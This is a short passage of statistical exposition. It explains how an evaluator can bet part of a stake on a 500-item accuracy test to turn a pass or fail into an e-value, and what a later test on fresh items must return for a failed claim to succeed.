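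A partial compromise is to keep some of the stake in reserve. On 500 items, the standard test passes a model that gets 368 or more right. A model with a true rate of exactly 70% does so about 4.3% of the time, which is below the 5% the test allows. An evaluator can bet 90 cents of a one-dollar stake on that event at fair odds and keep the other 10 cents. The e-value is then about 21 when the standard test passes and 0.1 when it fails. Power remains at 78%, and a claim that fails can still succeed later, but only if a test on fresh items returns an e-value of at least 200.
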